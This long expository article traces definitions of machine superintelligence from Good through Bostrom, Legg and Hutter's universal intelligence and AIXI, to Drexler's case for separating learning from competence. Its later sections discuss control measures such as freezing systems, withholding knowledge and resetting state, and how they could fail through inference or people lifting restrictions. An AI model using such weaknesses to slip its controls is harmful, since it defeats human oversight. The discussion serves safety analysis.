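Good's definition covers "all the intellectual activities" of people, but he didn't say whether learning is one of them. If it is, an ultraintelligent machine must be a far better learner than any person, and no frozen system can qualify. If it isn't, a frozen system could qualify by being good enough at everything else. In either case, being a far better learner than any person isn't enough to make a machine ultraintelligent, because the fast learner L from the chemistry example doesn't surpass anyone on its first day.

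There is a good case for counting learning among the intellectual activities in Good's definition, since the definition covers "all" of them. People work through textbooks and practise languages, and some do it better than others. Good himself treated a baby's first learning as part of its intellectual development.

Learning can look more like a change in what someone is able to do than like another activity, and people learn a good deal without trying. Good's 1959 lecture gives some support to this view. He defined learning as an organisation with an aim modifying its procedure in the light of experience, in a way that tends to improve the procedure. Playing chess would be a procedure, and learning would be a change to it. But he also called the method of making such changes a procedure, one "of type II", which experience can improve too. A machine could have a better method than people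 do, and so surpass them at learning. Good's terms therefore fit both readings of learning, as a change in ability and as an activity.

Whether learning counts as a separate activity matters less for activities that take a long time, because these usually include learning anyway. A frozen system could translate a page or prove a theorem better than anyone alive. But a biologist who spends ten years on one disease learns from each experiment what to try next, and by the end knows things that nobody knew at the start. To surpass that person over the whole ten years, a frozen system would have to use its own results, perhaps by keeping notes. Whether notes would be enough depends on how much it has to remember and how well it can use what it reads. Even if learning doesn't count as a separate activity, the definition is hard for a frozen system to meet, though not impossible.

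The word "can" in Good's definition raises a separate difficulty because it has two senses. A newborn can speak Chinese in the sense that it could learn to, while an adult who knows Chinese can speak it now. If Good meant the newborn's sense, an untaught machine that would surpass everyone after a few years of teaching is already ultraintelligent. His phrase "educable to ultra-intelligence" suggests that he meant the adult's sense, since a machine doesn't need educating to a level it has already reached. He wasn't strict about this, however. He also wrote that people would educate "the first ultraintelligent machine", which seems to apply the term before the machine's education is complete.

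Chalmers's restatement has the same ambiguity between learning capability and competence. He measures intelligence by behaviour and dispositions to behave, and a tendency to give expert answers after a year of teaching is also a disposition. Drexler, who later criticised Good, wanted separate words for the two concepts.

### A frozen designer and an untaught learner

The explosion Good described could continue even if none of the machines ever learned anything. Suppose a system is better than any engineer at designing machines but is frozen, so it never changes. When asked for a better designer, it produces a plan, and people or robots build the new machine. This second machine is also frozen, but it is a better designer, and it produces the plan for a third. If the designers need experiments, someone can put the results into the next machine's input.

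In Good's argument, competence at one activity, designing machines, is enough to set off an intelligence explosion. His earlier versions of the idea also required competence at only one activity. In a book review, *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) put the threshold between a machine inferior to people and one superior to them at the point where it "could do its own programming". In his 1959 lecture, an explosion starts once a machine is good enough to design a better one. A machine that surpassed every engineer at design but wrote poetry badly would fail the 1965 definition, yet it could still set off the explosion.

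Chalmers draws a similar conclusion, which the blog post *the singularity overview and framework* (2012) summarises. The argument requires some capacity that can amplify itself and that tends to go along with other useful capacities, such as the capacity to do science, but it doesn't depend on a general capacity called intelligence.

The series of machines does learn if it counts as one system. Under Good's 1959 definition, an organisation learns when it improves its procedure in the light of experience, which for him included reasoning. A laboratory that keeps replacing its designer with a better one learns in this sense, even if no designer itself learns. Because the designers also make the improvements, the laboratory gets better at improving, which Good called learning of type II.

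An untaught machine that learns very fast can't design anything on its first day, so step 3 of the argument is false of it and no explosion follows. Once people have taught it engineering, the outcome depends on how good an engineer it can become. It might reach the standard of a good engineer in a week and then level off, as the learner Q did in chemistry. Despite its speed, it would then never design a machine beyond human ability. The explosion requires a learner whose final level in machine design is above that of the best people, and it starts only when the learner surpasses them.

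Fast learning can't replace redesign either. A machine that improves by a fixed learning algorithm may approach a limit, as L does in chemistry. To go past that limit, someone has to change the algorithm or add equipment. Good's reply to the story about the reluctant machine relied on adding equipment.

Learning speed would matter a great deal for the kind of machine Good expected. If each new machine is a neural network that must be taught before it can design anything, the time spent teaching it limits how quickly the series can improve. With gains of 10% per generation, design ability doubles in a little over seven generations. If each machine needed 20 years of teaching, like a person, that would take about 145 years, too slow for an intelligence explosion. If each needed a week, it would take about 51 days. A new machine might need less teaching if it could use its predecessor's records,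 and Good imagined machines keeping a complete film of their experiences, but a new network would still have to learn from the film.

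## Bostrom, Legg and Hutter define intelligence by performance, 1998 to 2014

Later writers usually call a machine like Good's a "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. "Smarter" is as ambiguous as "more intelligent", since people call both quick learners and experts smart. Bostrom's other versions refer to performance. In *FAQ* (1998), posted online that August, he wrote "greatly outperforms" instead. His best-known version, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". He called this definition tentative.

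Bostrom's definitions deliberately leave open what the system is made of. His 1998 examples were a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue. The 2014 book considers AI, computer copies of individual human brains, biologically enhanced people, brains linked to computers, and organisations. These have no learning algorithm in common, but anyone can compare their results with a person's. The definitions also leave open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Bostrom set aside the metaphysics of mind, and the book is mainly about how a superintelligence might arise and what would follow.

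A definition could leave the implementation open and still require an intellect to learn far faster than people in virtually every field, so leaving it open is not in itself a reason to choose performance over learning. The interest in consequences is a better reason, because a system affects the world through what it does. But what it does over a year also depends on what it learns during that year. Someone worried about the fast learner L from the chemistry example would want to know its learning capability as well as its first-day score of 2.

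The phrase "practically every field" excludes chess programs such as Deep Fritz, although Bostrom allowed for restricted terms such as "engineering superintelligence". In 1998 he also excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are worse than a person at many others. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

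The words "practically" and "virtually" also avoid a small problem with Good's definition. A careful person never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can "far surpass" people at it. *Superintelligent*, a 2016 online glossary entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explicitly covers such cases by requiring a superintelligence to be better than all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, or at least to play as well as anything could. Yudkowsky treated this as the same concept as Good's, and his definition is also a standard of competence.

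### What Bostrom wrote about learning

Bostrom did not overlook learning. The 1998 paper suggests that machines could learn "in the same way a child does", by interacting with adults and objects. Bostrom thought Hebb's rule for strengthening connections more realistic than backpropagation, the usual method of training artificial neural networks, which he expected to cope badly with large ones. (Developers have since used it to train today's large language models.)

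In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that anyone building a machine with general intelligence would have to make learning central to the design from the start, instead of adding it later. He traced the idea to Turing's child machine and wrote that early AI programs mostly neglected learning.

The book also discusses "seed AI", which the online summary *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes as a modest AI that becomes an impressive one by improving its own architecture. Unlike Turing's child machine, which could learn while its basic rules stayed fixed, a seed AI would redesign itself. It could start out worse than people at most things, but it would need some competence at redesign from the beginning. In that respect it is closer to Good's machine designer than to an infant.

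One could argue that the book's concept of superintelligence requires learning. An early passage describes machines that match people in general intelligence as having common sense and "an effective ability to learn, reason, and plan". About twenty pages later, Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for systems with "a superhuman level of general intelligence". Together, these passages suggest that a superintelligence would learn better than people do, which would exclude a frozen system. But this is an inference, because the definition itself refers only to performance.

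Bostrom's 1998 paper defines superintelligence by performance and treats learning as one way to achieve it. He imagined human-level AIs that learn no new skills and whose software nobody improves, and argued that they would still get smarter if processors became faster. If speed doubled every 18 months, such an AI would think about 1,000 times as fast after 15 years. He called the result "weak superintelligence", meaning roughly the abilities of a human brain at a much higher speed. He also pointed out that once one AI excels in some field, others could load its program or connection strengths and immediately perform equally well without training.

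Speed also complicates the measurement of learning. The 2014 book, summarized online in *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't. In the chemistry example, L learns 20 times as fast as the person. A copy of the person's mind running at 20 times normal speed would learn as much as L in the same time, but it would have to read as many pages as the person, so its sample efficiency would be no better than the person's.

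### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence precisely enough to compare any two systems, whether people, animals or machines. They began by summing up ten expert definitions of human intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Several of the ten definitions mention learning or adapting. Legg and Hutter explored this by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and answered that it depends on the time scale. They argued that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while solving it eventually may take little intelligence, since an agent could try a vast number of answers. They concluded that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows.

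They criticised most standard intelligence tests for the same reason. These "static" tests measure what people know and how well they solve one-off problems. A "dynamic" test gives someone a series of problems with feedback after each, so the person has to adapt. Dynamic tests of people are expensive and more prone to examiner bias, but a computer could replace the examiner when the subject is a machine.

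Their formula works like a dynamic test. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Like food in animal experiments, rewards can guide an agent that doesn't understand instructions. The drawback is that an agent may do badly either because it can't do the task or because it hasn't worked out what the task is.

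An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *π* (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- *μ* (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
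- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The limit of 1 on total reward determines how much early rewards count relative to later ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first has about 90 and the second only 36. The second overtakes after 640 steps, so which agent is better depends on how long they run. Legg and Hutter could have discounted later rewards at a fixed rate, but any rate would favour a particular time scale.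 With a limit on the total instead, how much later rewards matter depends on the environment.

The factor 2^(−K(*μ*)) gives simpler environments more weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits the series and gives 58 as the next number, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter wanted their score to reward agents for making the simpler guess.

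*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) classes the measure with others based on performance in decision making, and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The dispute matters because simple tasks get far more weight than complex ones. If a simple game takes 20 bits to describe and chess takes 1,000, the simple game has a weight of about one in a million and chess about 10^(−301). Chess therefore adds almost nothing to the score of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. It scores lower than a very basic learner that keeps a table of its past actions and their rewards and usually repeats whatever worked best.

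Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher on their measure than some machine learning algorithms. If not, a machine could outscore people while being worse at chess, medicine and law, and so fall well short of Bostrom's definition.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The score also depends somewhat on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition and suggested that a practical test could use a sample of environments. In one version of the test, the examiner would have to reset the agent between environments, or the agent could "cheat" by learning how the examiner chose them.

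### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described some years earlier. Legg and Hutter derived their formula from that work. At each step AIXI does the following:

1. It considers every environment in *E* and works out how well each one fits what has happened so far.
2. It gives each environment a probability based on this fit and on the environment's simplicity.
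3. It considers every possible way of continuing, and calculates the reward it can expect on average across those environments.
4. It takes the best next action, receives a new observation and reward, and starts again.

AIXI learns through the first two steps, as its experience makes some environments more probable and rules others out. Bostrom describes a similar ideal agent by imagining sand spread over a sheet of paper, where each area is a possible world and simpler worlds have larger areas. When an observation rules out some worlds, the agent moves their sand to the remaining areas. Bostrom calls this "learning in its purest form". No computer could carry out the full calculation, so he sees AI as a search for practical approximations.

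Before its first observation, AIXI has only its preference for simple environments to guide it. At chess, it would have to discover the rules from its rewards, and Deep Blue would probably win the first game. AIXI is then in much the same position as L on its first day, yet by Legg and Hutter's definition AIXI is already as intelligent as any agent can be. If "performance" in Bostrom's definition means what a system can do now, AIXI would not yet meet that definition.

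Bostrom compares a system's performance with people's but doesn't specify when to measure it. Legg and Hutter add up an agent's rewards from its first step onwards, in environments it must learn about as it acts, so both its early mistakes and its later mastery affect the total. Their theory is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-authored, treats it as describing the endpoint of machine intelligence.

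### An example with two buttons

A much smaller version of the formula shows how it rewards learning. Suppose there are only two environments, both equally likely, and each lasts ten steps. At every step the agent presses a left or a right button. In one environment the left button pays 1 each time and the right one pays nothing, and in the other it is the reverse. The agent can't tell at the start which environment it is in. (To respect the limit on total reward, each payment would have to be 0.1, which would divide all the results by ten.)

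| Agent | Reward if left pays | Reward if right pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Starts with left, switches after two failures | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Starts with left, switches after one failure | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent that switches after one failure starts out ignorant but loses at most one payment. It averages 9.5, the highest average possible, because the first press is a guess that is right half the time. The agent that needs two failures learns more slowly and averages 9. Legg and Hutter point out that their score does not depend on how much computing an agent uses but does reflect how quickly it learns from data. The score reflects learning speed only through the rewards. If the game lasted a single step, all three agents would average 0.5, and the ability to learn would not affect the score.

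An agent can even do better without learning. Suppose a lamp lights up above the button that gives the reward. An agent with a built-in rule to press the button under the lamp earns 10 in both environments, and beats an agent that ignores the lamp and learns by trial and error. But if the lamp is equally likely to light up above either button, the agent that follows it averages only 5, while the agent that switches after one failure still averages 9.5.

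Built-in knowledge is therefore an advantage where it is reliable, but elsewhere an agent does better if it can learn. Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, so any simple built-in rule fails in some of them. An agent has to learn in order to do well across all of them, even though the formula has no term for learning. Bostrom's definition requires learning to a lesser degree, because it covers the domains that people care about. In many of these, such as arithmetic or anatomy, the right answers rarely change, so an expert that can no longer learn could still do very well in them.

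### How a fixed program can learn

The complete program of the agent that switches after one failure is to press left first, then repeat the last button if it paid and press the other if it didn't. The program doesn't change during the game, but the agent still improves with experience because its next press depends on a record of the last press and its result.

If someone erases that record before every step, the same program presses left ten times and averages 5, just like the agent that always presses left. So the system counts as a learner only if its description includes the record as well as the program.

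Every agent in Legg and Hutter's formula, including AIXI, is a fixed rule in this sense because *π* takes the whole history as its input. A neural network that retrains itself after each step also counts as one fixed rule, if *π* covers the learning algorithm as well as the parameters. The score does not distinguish between experience stored in an agent's parameters, in a notebook or in its current input. A frozen language model that improves at a task as worked examples accumulate in its input learns in the same way as the button-pressing agent, but it loses what it learned when someone clears the input.

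A programmer could also replace the button-pressing program with a table that earns the same score. The table would need 349,525 rows, one for every possible sequence of presses and payments over the first nine steps or fewer. Like Shannon and McCarthy, the philosopher Ned Block used such a table to object to tests of behaviour. Legg and Hutter replied that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

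Both the table and the short program learn during the game which button gives a reward, something neither author knew beforehand. The table's author worked out every response in advance, but that doesn't mean the table learns nothing, because the short program's author also decided in advance what it would do after a failure.

An engineer who looks only at the program file can truthfully report that nothing in it changed, even if a player who watches all ten steps correctly says that the agent learned which button to press. They should still agree that the average result is 9.5 with the record and 5 without it.

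## Eric Drexler's case for separating learning from competence, 2015 to 2020

Legg and Hutter's score combines an agent's early mistakes and its later mastery in a single number. Drexler wanted to separate learning capability from competence, partly because he thought developers could build safer machines if they could supply one and withhold the other. He made the case in a technical report in 2015, a talk in 2018 and a much longer report in 2019. His reviewers mostly did not dispute the distinction, but questioned whether developers would choose to build systems that maintain it.

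### The infant in a footnote

The infant analogy appears in the 2015 report, in a footnote to a list of open questions. Drexler asks there how to define "superintelligence", and observes that infants "lack adult competence, yet are considered intelligent because of their ability to learn". He compares infants only with adults and mentions no expert, human or machine. He then quotes Good's definition, puts the words "all the intellectual activities" in italics, and concludes that superhuman learning and superhuman competence "must be sharply distinguished". (He traces the report to a talk in December 2014 and to conversations with Minsky around 1990. Minsky had remarked that, for an infant, learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water.)

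With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. People call a newborn intelligent because it can learn, although it can do almost nothing yet.
2. Imagine a newborn whose learning capability is far beyond any person's.
3. At birth it can't do arithmetic, play chess or hold a conversation, so it doesn't meet Good's definition. (This holds even if learning counts as one of the intellectual activities, since the newborn fails at the others.)
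4. Yet it has far more of the property that makes people call an ordinary newborn intelligent.
5. So Good's definition leaves out one of the things people mean by "intelligence".

Good could accept Drexler's argument, because he defined "ultraintelligent", and a newborn can be intelligent without being ultraintelligent. Good's term applies to machines that can already design better machines, which a newborn can't do. Still, the argument is a reason not to treat Good's definition, or Bostrom's, as a full account of what it would mean for a machine to be more intelligent than people.

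The first step is also open to question, because people may call newborns intelligent for what they expect them to become. If a child learned to talk in a week but never got beyond the level of a two-year-old, people would soon stop calling the child intelligent. This suggests that the analogy depends on how far a learner eventually gets as well as how fast it learns, though it doesn't justify a definition based on present competence.

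In 2015 Drexler used "superintelligence" for both learning capability and competence, and did not propose separate words for them. He warned that the term did not imply any particular competence. In this usage, a newly made learner that knows no chemistry can be superintelligent, and so can a theorem prover that is useless at everything else. Readers have to tell from context which property he means.

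### Removing knowledge and keeping the ability to learn

The footnote grew out of the report's main proposal, a way to produce a learner that knows as little as possible. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published the report, described this as separating learning capacity from domain knowledge.

Drexler imagined a future in which AI systems can already write better AI systems, nobody understands how they work, economic pressure ensures that people will use them, and nobody knows how to control them fully. He suggested having such a system rewrite an AI program to be as short as possible while still being able to learn, which he called "intelligence distillation". The "MDL" in the report's title stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest description of something.

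Suppose the best program is the shortest one that can pass tests in physics, law and languages after a course of lessons. Of three candidates, a 900-megabyte program passes without the lessons, a 40-megabyte program passes only after them, and a 5-megabyte program fails even then. The 40-megabyte program is therefore the best. The other 860 megabytes in the largest program contain mostly things that lessons could replace.

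Vocabulary would be among the first things distillation removed, since it takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach. A learner can't work it out unaided, because logic doesn't determine which sounds people use for "water". If each of 20 words could take any of 1,000 forms, even a very intelligent learner would have only a one in 10^60 chance of guessing them all. Much of history and biology also depends on how things happened to turn out. Drexler expected that most of the knowledge a distilled learner had to keep would be in fields such as mathematics, logic and statistics.

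The first distillation would leave a system that can learn but has little competence. Teachers would then give copies of this learner different lessons, which they had chosen and recorded, to produce specialists in fields such as aircraft design. They could distil a specialist again to remove its ability to learn while keeping its competence.

According to Drexler, machine learning in 2015 already kept learning algorithms separate from what they had learned. He proposed distillation in case the two became entangled in more advanced systems.

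### The child, the expert and the amnesiac

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk in London, Drexler argued that people call a child intelligent because the child can learn, and an expert intelligent because the expert can solve difficult problems. He called learning and competence "dissociable components of intelligence". Adding the expert makes the argument stronger than it was with the infant alone. The child shows that people don't always require competence before they call someone intelligent, and the expert is meant to show that they don't always require learning.

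The second half needs more support, because real experts keep learning. Drexler (2019) supports it with a thought experiment in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report with the same title as the talk. If a drug or a neurological defect stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, the scientist could still solve hard problems, and other people would still recognise the scientist's intelligence. In a later essay, *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Drexler refers to the real condition, anterograde amnesia.

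But to solve the problem, the scientist still has to remember the question and which approaches have failed while working on it. The example therefore separates competence from lasting learning but not from short-term adaptation, which a language model also keeps when it is frozen.

Drexler's other example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and the learning algorithm makes rewarded actions more likely. He pointed out that the reward shapes the program's behaviour during training but is not used when the program performs the task afterwards. A program that has learned Go by receiving a point for each win will play just as well without the points.

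This is not true of every trained program. Training could also produce something like the agent that switches buttons after one failure, which has to see its rewards and so keeps learning after training ends.

### Four contrasts between people and AI systems

The 2019 report compares people and AI systems in four respects:

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and learning | Unified | Separable |
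| Nature of experience | Individual, one thing after another | Pooled from many systems at once |
| Learning from experience | Inherent | Optional |
| Knowledge transfer | Instruction and study | Download |

The first and third rows restate the main distinction. People can hardly avoid learning from what they do, but developers can choose whether an AI system learns from its actions. A system can also learn without acting, such as from records of what other systems did. In 1998, Bostrom had already pointed out the contrast in the last row.

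The second row concerns the speed of learning. Drexler's example was self-driving cars, which send their experience to a central developer. *N* cars gather a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would take. If a developer needs ten million hours of driving and each car drives two hours a day, one car would take nearly 14,000 years, while 100,000 cars would take 50 days. (Tesla was making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware at the time.) The training cost per car also falls to 1/*N*, because every car can use the result.

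However, pooling doesn't improve sample efficiency, because the fleet still needs ten million hours of driving. The fleet's advantage is more experience, which a person with 100,000 bodies would also have.

Drexler thought that people overlook these contrasts because they model machines on themselves. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, calls this rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his view. Drexler's argument does start from a human child and a human expert, but only to show that "intelligent" has two uses. The table gives his reasons for thinking that learning ability and competence need not go together in machines.

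### Learning as one capability among others

Drexler's 2019 report complicates this separation by arguing that the ability to learn is itself a capability. In people, learning to program seems quite different from programming a machine, since learning changes the person's own brain and programming changes something outside it. A computer system can gain a capability either by changing itself or by leaving itself unchanged and building or training another system that has the capability.

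Even if being good at learning is a kind of competence, the ability to produce competence at a task differs from competence at the task itself. A running coach, for example, can train champions without being able to run fast, and a champion may not know how to train anyone else.

Drexler used this idea to define general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He assigned that ability to a collection of AI systems, which he called comprehensive AI services, rather than to any single machine. Some of these systems would develop others, which would translate books or design aircraft. The collection would have a high learning capability even if every system in it were frozen, like a laboratory that keeps replacing one frozen machine designer with a better one.

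### Why the distinction mattered for safety

Drexler thought that controlling an AI system requires its behaviour to be fairly predictable. If using an ability always meant learning, every intelligent system would keep changing and might become unstable. If the two are separate, developers can train a system, freeze it, test it and release identical copies. Each release is then "a fixed, stable software object". Drexler adds in the 2015 report that starting every task from the same state makes behaviour consistent and helps engineers find faults.

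In the 2018 talk, Drexler gave the example of a superhuman translator. It might contain a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and human motives, because such knowledge improves translations, but it only turns one string of characters into another. It doesn't have to retain anything from one book or get better at translating the next.

Freezing a system has limits as a safety measure. A frozen translator gives a consistent response to a given input, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and it may fail on a sentence that nobody tried. People can also use a frozen system to cause harm even when it works as intended. Drexler acknowledged that highly capable AI services could help criminals, make products more addictive, or help someone build a dangerous self-directed agent. In 2015, he had warned that people could combine safe specialist systems into a dangerous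 whole, and that no sharp line separates designing a circuit from planning a strategy.

The other safety measure is to limit what a learner is taught. A strong learner that starts with very little knowledge can learn only what its teachers give it and what it can infer. If they teach it aerodynamics and leave out politics and human language, it should become an aircraft designer that knows almost nothing about people.

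By 2019 Drexler relied less on restricting knowledge. In the later report, he argues that a system can have broad knowledge and still stick to a narrow task, as the translator does. This fits how developers now build language models, which learn from huge amounts of text on almost every subject. His argument also implies that safety depends more on controlling which tasks a system performs and less on restricting what it knows.

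### Would a system with both be more useful?

After the 2018 talk, an audience member asked whether a system that combined general learning with universal competence would be more useful or competitive than a system with only one of them. Drexler replied that general learning algorithms were very plausible, including algorithms that choose or invent other learning algorithms. But he doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea, and asked what reward would teach the same system organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control tennis-playing robots. He saw these as separate tasks and thought of them as separate services.

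This reply does not show that a combined system would be less useful. It also underestimated how much a system could learn from one simple objective. In February 2019, a month after Drexler's longer report, OpenAI published GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in a large collection of text. GPT-2 did well on several language tasks without being trained specifically for them. Predicting text can teach a model some chemistry and some Greek at the same time, though it is less clear that it can teach tennis.

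*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the 2019 report, criticises the report for neglecting "foundation models", which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report gave the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

Foundation models are evidence against Drexler's expectation of many specialised systems, but not against his distinction between learning and competence. Developers usually freeze them before release, so they are broadly competent but learn nothing lasting during use. To show that learning and competence belong together, a critic has to argue that a system that keeps learning would be better still.

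Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argued, roughly, that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if many AI services need similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to combine them in one system. It would be even more efficient if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. But Ngo thought such a system would be the kind of general AI that safety researchers were already worried about, rather than a service with a fixed role.

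Ngo also doubted that people could divide every complex task into separate parts. While writing his comments, for example, he kept an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and updated it often. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the comments, unless they shared nearly everything.

As a partial answer, Drexler's 2015 report suggests that a system could learn quickly while working on a task and then return to its original state. This keeps the product fixed but can waste a lot of time. Suppose an assistant needs two hours to learn about a client's affairs and one hour for each job. Ten jobs take 12 hours if it remembers the client and 30 hours if it starts afresh each time. The client would have good reason to choose the assistant that remembers, even if it is harder to test.

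In *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post about the 2019 report, the blogger Scott Alexander predicted similar pressure on a larger scale. He expected people to build self-directed agents eventually if these were more effective than services, and said he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. The report argues that such agents would be harder to build and no more valuable. Whether that is true depends on how well separate systems can share what they know, which was difficult to judge in 2019.

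### Competence that goes out of date

An expert AI system that stops learning gradually goes out of date. Laws change, companies reorganise and new roads open, so a system that was right about them last year may now be wrong. Even someone who cares only about competence therefore has a reason to want learning.

Drexler proposed centralized learning. Many copies of a system send their experience to a developer, who uses it to train a new version, tests it, and distributes it to the copies. If there are *N* copies and the developer promptly corrects each new kind of error, the chance that a particular copy will be the first to encounter a given error is at most one in *N*. A car that learned only from its own experience would have to make a mistake before learning to avoid it, but with 100,000 cars learning centrally, a driver would almost always benefit from a correction prompted by another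 car's mistake.

As Drexler himself noted, this works best when many systems do similar work. It helps much less with knowledge that only one user needs. An assistant in a small firm might have to learn that one customer always pays late and that the manager hates long emails. Few other assistants could benefit from this, and the firm may not want to send it to a central developer. The next update may also come too late, for example when a research assistant learns on Monday why an experiment failed and needs that knowledge on Tuesday.

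Some tasks provide almost no experience to pool. Slate Star Codex gives the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack, for which there are few past cases. According to the review, Drexler agreed that such tasks may require a system to learn "on the fly", but said it would still be providing a service. This fits his definition of a service as a task performed for a client, but learning on the fly gives up some of the safety benefit, because the system may behave differently by the end of a task from how it behaved in testing.

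The 2015 report had already allowed a limited form of continuing learning. In Drexler's example of an engineering system, one specialist keeps a catalogue of successful designs for the others to use later. The specialists stay the same while the catalogue grows. Engineers can read the catalogue and remove entries, which is much harder to do with a network's parameters. But the catalogue can only store what someone has found a way to write down, and much expertise is hard to put in writing.

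The objection has since become more prominent. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* presents the podcaster's view that continual learning, the ability to keep improving during use without losing earlier abilities, is necessary and unsolved. Patel expects its absence to be a huge bottleneck in replacing most white-collar workers. If Patel is right, a system that doesn't learn during use could do well in an examination and still be a poor employee after six months.

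Central updates and catalogues answer the objection by moving learning outside the frozen system. They show, as Drexler wanted to, that the part that does the work need not also learn, but not that an organisation can stay competent for long if no part of it learns.

### What an infant already knows

Infants are born expecting the world to have certain kinds of structure, and they would learn much more slowly without these expectations. Suppose a language could follow any of 1,024 grammars, and each sentence a child hears rules out half of those that remain. A child who considers all 1,024 needs ten sentences to find the right one, while a child born expecting one of only eight needs three. Neither child knows any words at birth, but the second learns faster because it already knows more about languages. However, it will never learn a language whose grammar is not among the eight.

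Drexler's 2015 report attributes infants' ability to learn languages to strong expectations about abstract structure, combined with very weak expectations about vocabulary and other details. The distilled learner would likewise keep whatever general knowledge it needed in order to learn, and teachers would give it general lessons in how to learn before any specialised ones. Drexler claimed that a small amount of general knowledge is enough, and pointed out as evidence that infants can grow up to become professors.

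A child can grow up to be a professor of chemistry, but it takes decades, most of them spent talking, playing and reading about many subjects. The example therefore doesn't show that chemistry lessons alone would be enough. A pupil without language would miss the most efficient kind of teaching and might have to learn partly from rewards and punishments, like the child in Turing's example who has to guess the words of a poem and is hit for each wrong guess. Drexler suggested that specialist systems could work with mathematical expressions and engineering specifications instead, while a separate system talked to people.

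How much a distilled learner has to know also depends on the length of the course. A program may need a lot of built-in knowledge to pass the tests after a week of lessons, while a much shorter and slower program might pass after a century of them. The minimum knowledge for a "general learner" therefore depends on the particular lessons and tests. Drexler wrote that a suitable measure of length would have to account for the content of the curriculum and the vague idea of "learning to learn", among other things.

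Because learning depends on knowledge, the idea of a learner with no competence at all is less plausible, but learning capability is still different from competence. The child who expects eight grammars can't yet speak any of those languages, even though they can learn any of them very quickly.

### How long ignorance lasts

The superhuman infant is harmless at birth because it can't do anything, but the better it is at learning, the shorter this harmless period will be. The learner L needed about 429 hours to match the frozen expert in chemistry, while one that learned a hundred times as fast would need about 4.3 hours.

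Drexler proposed controls that did not depend on the learner being slow. Its teachers would control its lessons, because a learner with no information about politics can't study politics, however fast it is. They could also restore it to a saved state after each task to stop it from accumulating knowledge, and could finally remove its ability to learn.

The weak point in withholding knowledge from a system is that the system may infer it. Vocabulary can't be inferred, but a learner that knew quantum mechanics and a few physical constants could in principle calculate a lot of chemistry. Drexler acknowledged that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of ordinary knowledge about the world. A system can also learn from its tasks. One that designs bridges will learn something about the weather from the wind loads in its instructions, and something about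 its clients from what they ask it to build.

Keeping a superhuman learner ignorant protects people only as long as someone maintains the restrictions, and some people would benefit from lifting them. The 2019 report lists incentives to break safety guidelines as a subject for further study. Anyone who obtained a copy of the distilled learner could teach it whatever they liked, and within hours or weeks it might know everything important. A frozen specialist is safer in this respect because giving it more to read doesn't permanently change what it can do, though someone with the right equipment could retrain it.

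### Ngo's contrast between training for tasks and generalising

In 2020 Ngo proposed a different division, based on how a system comes to do well at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system specifically for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can use its experience of other tasks to understand new ones with little or no specific training. Ngo compared the task-based approach to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people still have to adapt to each use. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were early examples of the generalisation-based approach.

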